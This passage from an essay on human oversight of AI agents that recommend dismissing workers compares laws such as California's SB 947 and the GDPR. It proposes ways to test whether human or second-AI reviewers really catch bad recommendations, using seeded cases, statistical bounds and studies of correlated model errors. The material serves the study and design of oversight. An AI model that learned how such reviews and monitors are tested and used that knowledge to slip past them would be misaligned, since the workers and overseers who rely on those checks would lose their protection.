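| California privacy rules | No. The manager analyzed no other information. | The worker has a right to advance notice, and to an opt-out or an appeal to a human. |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not. It looks like a token gesture. | The employer needs an exception, and usually has to offer human intervention. |
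| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Possibly. The manager had the training and authority to refuse. | Perhaps nothing. |
| Platform Work Directive | Unclear. A human approved the decision, but may not have taken it in any real sense. | The worker can demand reasons and a new review. |
| British test | Probably not. | The dismissal may stand, but the worker can respond and contest it. |

In California, the manager could probably satisfy SB 947 just by opening the shift log and finding the late arrivals there, because the log is data the agent used. That might also satisfy the privacy agency, if the manager analyzed the log rather than glancing at it. The Amsterdam court would probably still want to know why nobody had talked to the worker.

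A dismissal that looks like one a human manager would have made is the easiest to corroborate, because some record, accurate or not, usually supports a plausible reason. SB 947 therefore gives the least protection when the reviewer is least likely to doubt the decision.

### The sponsors' case and the employers' objection

SB 947's supporters were mainly worried about employers whose AI systems make decisions with no human involved. The bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, argued that workers had no safeguards against such systems (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026). The committee's analysis quotes a coalition of unions and privacy groups citing a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a résumé website. The survey found that 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and that a fifth of those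 let it make final decisions without human input, which would be 12% of all the managers surveyed. That figure may well be too high, but where managers do this, even a brief review would be an improvement.

Checking an AI against its own data can also be useful when the AI has misread accurate data. The same analysis describes a company whose cameras watched its delivery drivers for unsafe driving. The system penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, and some missed out on bonuses they should have been eligible for. A reviewer who watched the same footage would have seen what happened.

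Employers objected that the duties were too broad and too expensive. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce predicted heavy compliance burdens and costly litigation "for even the smallest of employers", and warned that the bill would discourage tools that could reduce bias. The Business Software Alliance complained that one AI-assisted dismissal could fall under the state's civil rights regulations, its privacy rules and SB 947, each with different definitions. *No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) quotes an employers' lawyer, Danielle Ochs, who said that "10 hoops" for each tool didn't reflect reality.

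It is hard to believe that the act is "unworkable" for a shop that dismisses one person a year. The shop has to check some records, send one notice and perhaps answer one request for data. The argument is stronger for a large warehouse, because the act covers discipline as well as dismissal. If the warehouse's system issued 100 warnings a day and each took 15 minutes to check, the reviews would take 25 hours a day, about the work of three full-time staff, and the company would be tempted to rush them.

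The employers' strongest point is that "primarily" is undefined, so they can't be sure when the duties begin. A cautious employer can deal with this by reviewing every dismissal an AI recommends. The uncertainty is worse for workers, who may never receive a notice if their employer decides it relied on the AI only a little.

### Three critics of human oversight rules

Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) uses "quasi-automation" for systems that include people only as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism". Wagner argues that rules for fully automated decisions stop applying once a person rubber-stamps the decisions, and SmarterArticles applies this argument to SB 947. A company can therefore avoid the rules by adding a reviewer who changes nothing. Wagner proposed judging a person's role by factors such as their time, qualifications, information and authority.

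This criticism applies best to Article 22 and the California privacy rules, which depend on whether a human took part. Regulators have tried to answer it by requiring the involvement to be meaningful. The Amsterdam ruling shows that a court can enforce that requirement, but the Uber drivers lost the first round and had to appeal. The criticism is less damaging to SB 947, which still applies when a human signs off if the employer relied primarily on the AI.

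In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish was concerned for the person who signs off. She argued that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples was the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Much of the criticism fell on the pilots, although the autopilot had disconnected and left them with a confusing situation.

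A reviewer with one page and five minutes is in a similar position. SB 947 rightly penalizes the employer and not the reviewer, but the company may still blame the reviewer internally. The notice tells the worker that a human corroborated the output, so if the dismissal turns out to be wrong, the company can point to that person. Reviewers would be wise to record what they received and how long they had.

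Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies and argues, from research on how people use algorithms, that reviewers mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. It concludes that the policies give a false sense of security and let agencies adopt flawed tools without fixing them. It proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to examine both.

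Green wrote about governments, which owe the public a justification that a private business may not. Applying his proposal to employers would probably keep AI agents out of dismissals for now, since the evidence it requires doesn't seem to exist. The disagreement with SB 947's sponsors depends largely on what employers would do without the law. Even a weak review helps if employers would otherwise let an AI dismiss people unreviewed. But if they would otherwise be too nervous to use one, a law that legitimizes AI recommendations signed by a human could leave workers worse off.

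### Does any law check whether reviewers refuse?

None of these laws requires an employer to report how often its reviewers reject a recommendation, or to test reviewers with one known to be bad. SB 947 requires notice only to workers who were disciplined or dismissed. A company whose reviewers approved all 1,000 recommended dismissals could send 1,000 notices and still comply with the act, as long as someone had checked each output against some data.

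SmarterArticles reports that a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the federal labor board in 2018 that the company's system generated warnings and terminations for low productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon's warehouse in Baltimore had about 2,500 full-time workers and had dismissed roughly 300 for inefficiency in just over a year. After The Verge published the letter in 2019, Amazon replied that supervisors could override the process. Without a count of the overrides, an outsider can't tell whether supervisors ever did.

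Some rules come close to requiring a measure of how often reviewers reject an automated system's recommendations. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated systems' individual decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part, but it doesn't mention a rejection rate. California's civil rights regulations require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. If those records include rejected recommendations, an investigator could count them.

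The British regulator's guidance comes closest, treating how often and why reviewers accept or reject an AI's output as a key part of monitoring. If reviewers routinely agree and can't show that they genuinely assessed the output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The guidance is not a statute, and it sets no minimum number of refusals. This is sensible because a good agent may give its reviewers little to refuse.

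SB 947 puts the burden of proof on employers, which gives those in California their own reason to keep such records. A few documented refusals of bad recommendations would do more to convince a judge that an employer's review was genuine than many signatures would.

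## How could a company find out whether its review works?

Refusals of real recommendations accumulate slowly, and a company often can't tell whether each refusal was right. It can learn faster by giving reviewers test cases whose right answers it knows, or by changing what reviewers see and comparing their decisions. Airports have tested security staff with known cases for many years, and a company can use their records to estimate how much such tests can prove.

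### Seeded cases

Airports produce seeded cases with threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. The officer at the screen, called a screener, presses a button on noticing something suspicious and learns immediately whether it was a test. Many countries require this by regulation, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

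Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined four years of records from one European airport, covering 728 screeners and almost 1.2 million test images. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more test images also caught more smuggled items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the test images, so a company should expect its reviewers to do somewhat worse on real cases than on seeded ones.

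To seed a dismissal, somebody other than the reviewer could take a closed file, disguise the people in it and introduce a fault that makes dismissal wrong. For example:

- the log records when employees signed in to the till instead of when they arrived;
- the written warning is dated after the last late arrival;
- two colleagues with the same record kept their jobs;
- the worker had approved leave on several of the dates.

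The company should then run its agent on the altered file, so that the recommendation reads like any other. Some of the faults should be impossible to find in the agent's file, because otherwise the test checks only whether the reviewer reads carefully. A colleague can play the worker and answer if the reviewer phones. Whoever planted the case also has to make sure that an approval never reaches payroll.

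The test also needs cases where the AI manager's decision is sound, to show how often the reviewer wrongly rejects one. The airport's records lacked usable data on false alarms, so Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate the screeners' sensitivity. A company that builds its own cases can easily avoid this problem. Most of the work is in writing the cases, which takes perhaps half a day each. The company also has to keep replacing them, since reviewers may start to recognize old ones. That may be why the airport's average detection rate rose over the four years, though the screeners may have improved instead.

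### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a reviewer stops every one of n seeded bad cases. If the reviewer's true catch rate is c, and the cases are independent and equally hard, the chance of this perfect score is c to the power n. The 95% lower bound is the catch rate at which that chance is only 5%:

c = 0.05^(1/n)

| Bad cases, all stopped | 95% lower bound on the catch rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
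| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

Even a reviewer who misses 45% of bad decisions would catch 5 out of 5 about one time in 20. If the reviewer catches 20 out of 20, the company can be fairly confident that they catch at least 86% of bad decisions. If the reviewer misses one of the 20, that minimum falls to 78%.

A small test can show that a review is bad more easily than it can show that one is good. If a reviewer stops none of five bad cases, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 45% on the share of bad cases the reviewer would stop, which is low enough to conclude that the review needs to change.

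A shop that dismisses one person a year has too few real cases to measure how often its reviewer stops bad recommendations. If one recommendation in ten is bad, collecting 20 bad ones would take about 200 years. The shop has to invent cases or pool cases with other employers. If 20 shops each give their reviewer one made-up bad recommendation and all 20 reviewers stop it, their average catch rate is probably at least 86%, though any one reviewer could still be poor.

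Comparing individual reviewers takes many more cases. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 test images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. That is adequate for a first impression, but a score that has consequences for the person tested should ideally reach 0.9, which took between 357 and 728 images. A company with 20 cases should therefore use the results to improve its procedure, not to reward or punish reviewers.

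The bound also applies only to the kinds of cases in the test. If a reviewer refuses 20 absurd purchases, the company learns almost nothing about how well they would review dismissals, and 20 files with the same arithmetic error would test only whether the reviewer can catch errors in arithmetic. If the test includes five cases of each of four kinds of fault, a perfect score supports a bound of 55% for each kind.

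### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

A reviewer can also record a decision from the raw file, then read the agent's memo and record a final decision. Comparing the two shows the company how often the memo changed the reviewer's mind, and in which direction. Suppose a manager would dismiss 8 of 20 workers based on the raw files, and seven more after reading the memos. If the manager can name a document they had overlooked in each of those seven cases, the agent helped. Otherwise, the manager probably just deferred to it.

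Experiments suggest that people who decide before seeing an AI's advice are more independent of it, though not always more accurate. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including having them decide first. Participants relied on wrong advice less than when they were only given explanations, but they liked the most effective designs least. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Deciding first could therefore raise the false block rate as well as the catch rate, so a company should check both with seeded cases.

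The reviewer must also be unable to guess the recommendation. Hiding the memo achieves little if the reviewer only receives files of workers the agent wants to dismiss, so the company can mix in files where the agent recommended a warning or no action. Reviewing without the agent's summary takes longer. The extra time is reasonable for dismissals but would not be for hundreds of small purchases.

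### Changing the file

Researchers have long used altered documents to detect discrimination. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent about 5,000 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago under randomly assigned names, and résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A company could test its reviewers in the same way by giving two groups the same dismissal file under different names.

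But small biases show up only over thousands of decisions, so the name test is more practical to run on the agent, which can process that many altered files overnight.

Reversing the recommendation is a better test for human reviewers, because the effect is likely to be larger. The agent writes two memos on the same facts, one arguing for dismissal and one for a final warning, and each goes to half of the reviewers. If 80% choose dismissal after the first memo and 30% after the second, the recommendation has changed the result in at least half of the cases. An effect that large would usually show up with 15 to 20 reviews of each version. Four managers would be enough if each reviewed eight files, for 32 reviews in total, and nobody saw both versions of the same file.

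A company should also change something that ought to matter, such as removing the only written warning from an employee's file. A reviewer who still gives the same answer probably isn't reading the file, whereas giving the same answer when only the name changes means treating people equally in that respect.

### A second person who gathers the facts

None of these tests protects the worker in a real case if the record is wrong. To protect the worker, someone has to collect the facts without relying on what the agent selected, and hear the worker's side before the decision. Acas, the British public body that helps resolve workplace disputes, already advises employers in its code of practice to have different people investigate misconduct and hold the disciplinary hearing, where practicable. Employment tribunals can increase compensation by up to 25% if an employer unreasonably ignores the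 code.

After each investigation, the company can also record which important facts the agent left out of its file or got wrong. If investigators find such an error in 6 of 20 files, a review that relies on the agent's file alone isn't safe, however carefully the reviewer reads it. Investigation takes more work than the other methods, several hours per case, but it is also the most likely to uncover a false log.

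### Published figures, outside audits and appeals

An override rate is more informative when the company also publishes the reasons for the overrides. "We could not confirm the late arrivals" indicates that someone checked the facts, while "we have nobody to cover the shifts" indicates a business concern. The company should publish the results of seeded cases, including the false block rate, alongside the override rate. It should not set a target for refusals, because reviewers could meet it by refusing proposals that nobody cares about. A small shop that published a single case would identify its former employee, so it should pool its figures with other employers'.

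Outside auditors can check what the company reports. They should choose closed cases at random, including both refusals and approvals, because a company that picks the files will pick good ones. If they find no bad decisions among 20 approvals, the same formula puts the 95% upper bound on the share of bad approvals at 14%. To bring it below 5%, they would need 59 approvals with none bad. To limit hindsight bias, they should see each file as it stood on the day of the decision, without learning how the replacement worked out. Manheim and Homewood note that auditing logs for past errors is effective only if the audit can establish what happened, so the auditors should also contact some of the dismissed workers.

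Appeals take little of the company's time because it hears one only when a worker objects. They can also reveal facts that everyone at the company missed. Each successful appeal identifies a bad decision that the reviewer let through, which the company can reuse as a seeded case. But workers who have found another job, or who expect to lose, may never appeal, so an absence of successful appeals is weak evidence that the review works. The appeal should go to someone who took no part in the decision, and the worker should stay on the payroll until it ends.

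### A dismissal for lateness, step by step

Suppose an agent recommends, as Luna did at Andon Market, dismissing an assistant who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The company assigns the case to three people.

| Step | Who | What they see | What they write down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record keeper | The recommendation and every message anyone sent the agent about the case | The date and the agent's model; then locks the documents |
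| 2 | Investigator | Shift log, camera or alarm records, rota, handbook, warnings and colleagues' attendance, but no recommendation | Each confirmed late arrival, how the manager responded, and the worker's explanation |
| 3 | Reviewer | The investigator's file, but no recommendation | A provisional decision, with reasons for rejecting milder penalties |
| 4 | Reviewer | The recommendation and the messages to the agent | A final decision, and the fact behind any change |
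| 5 | Record keeper | Everything | Nothing new; stores the full record for audit |

Before meeting the worker, the investigator explains that dismissal is possible and shares the list of late arrivals, so that the worker can correct it. The company also decides in advance which findings will lead to a refusal:

- nobody can produce a dated written warning, or the lateness stopped after it;
- independent records don't confirm enough late arrivals to meet the handbook's threshold;
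- someone with a similar record kept their job, and no relevant difference explains this;
- illness, protected leave or a change to the rota accounts for much of the lateness.

A final warning instead of the proposed dismissal counts as an override. If the reviewer sends the file back for more evidence, the record keeper logs a delay and counts it as a refusal only if the dismissal doesn't go ahead. Otherwise the company could inflate its refusal count by asking for more evidence.

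At Andon Market, the investigator would have noticed immediately that the agent's file was incomplete, because Luna had formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. The other 11 would strengthen the case for dismissal, but the investigator would also find that Luna had let them pass, and the reviewer would have to decide whether that excused them. In step 4, the reviewer would see that staff had asked whether the worker was "really the right fit" and could give the recommendation less weight because of it. The reviewer could still reasonably approve the dismissal if there was a dated warning followed by several late arrivals. Otherwise, the company's own rules would call for a warning.

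The record should include the original recommendation, both of the reviewer's decisions, the evidence, and when each person opened the documents. The same record would help a California employer show that it had met SB 947's duty to corroborate the AI's output.

### Do the tests change what they measure?

Reviewers who know about seeded cases will probably be more careful than usual. But if the company keeps seeding cases, they have to be careful with every file, because they can't tell which ones are tests. Buser and colleagues studied screeners who knew the software was monitoring them, and the screeners' scores still predicted how they did in covert tests.

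The objection is more serious for a small shop. The airport added a weapon to about 3% of its images, so nearly every bag a screener saw was real. In a shop that reviews 20 seeded cases and one real dismissal in a year, the reviewer will assume that any file is a test and look for the planted fault, which would inflate the catch rate. The reviewer might also take the real case less seriously. A shop can reduce this problem by sharing a reviewer with other employers, so that there are enough real cases to hide the seeded ones.

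Seeded cases may also be easier to catch because they look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners examined bags from a sample of 600 test images. In about one image in six, the added item lay at an unnatural angle to the other objects, which made it easier to find. The researchers estimated that removing this flaw would raise the share of missed items only from 11.7% to 12.8%. This could be a bigger problem with dismissal files, where a reviewer may notice an invented colleague or an unusually neat log. Real cases that an appeal or an arbitrator later reversed are the best source of test cases, because their faults once looked plausible to somebody.

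### Delay and cost

A slower review can hurt colleagues who have to cover for the worker, and customers who find the shop closed. The company can limit the review to, say, five working days and meanwhile stop scheduling the worker to open the shop alone. Another week makes little difference when the lateness has gone on for months. If the worker is violent, the manager can send them home on full pay while the review continues.

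The three-person review might take 12 hours and, at $60 an hour, cost $720, less than a tenth of Andon Market's monthly rent. A shop that dismisses one person a year can afford this, although it may have to borrow an investigator from another business. Writing 20 seeded cases at half a day each would cost several thousand dollars more, which is a lot for one shop but little for a trade association with 100 members. The company that supplies the agent could also provide the cases, but it has an interest in good results, so somebody else should choose and score them.

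### Could a second AI be the reviewer?

A second AI system would be much cheaper. It can read every message in a file within minutes, and a company can test it on hundreds of seeded cases. Anthropic's automated check caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did, so an AI reviewer can be better than an inattentive person. How much the second AI adds depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first.

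Recent evidence suggests that different AI models often make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two models are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have this correlation, the second is wrong in about 60% of the cases where the first is wrong (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92). The second model would therefore catch about 40% of the first one's errors, compared with 92% if their errors were independent.

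Adding more models helps less when they tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The effective number of independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. By the same measure, human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset.

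Neither experiment involved dismissals, but Kim and colleagues also found shared errors when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to personnel decisions. Using a different type of system may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, an AI "decision model" that also scores work against written criteria.

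Some evidence favors using a different model for the review. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its independence. A review by a weaker model from another developer did no better than one by the original model. The study was small and had one author, and even the mixed pair missed over 40% of the errors.

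At Andon Market, a second AI would probably have approved the dismissal, since most models in the company's replays also recommended it. An AI reviewer is more useful when given specific tasks than when asked for its opinion. It can search for the dated warning, compare the treatment of every employee who was late, and list the claims in the memo that no document supports. Similarly, in Anthropic's Project Vend, making the shopkeeping agent double-check prices and delivery times was among the most effective changes, while the AI "CEO" may have been a hindrance. A person still has to talk to the worker and make the decision.

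A company that uses a second AI should test the two systems together on seeded cases and count the errors they share. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure shared mistakes. The company should repeat the tests whenever either system's model changes, as Luna's has, because a new model may make mistakes that reviewers have not learned to look for.
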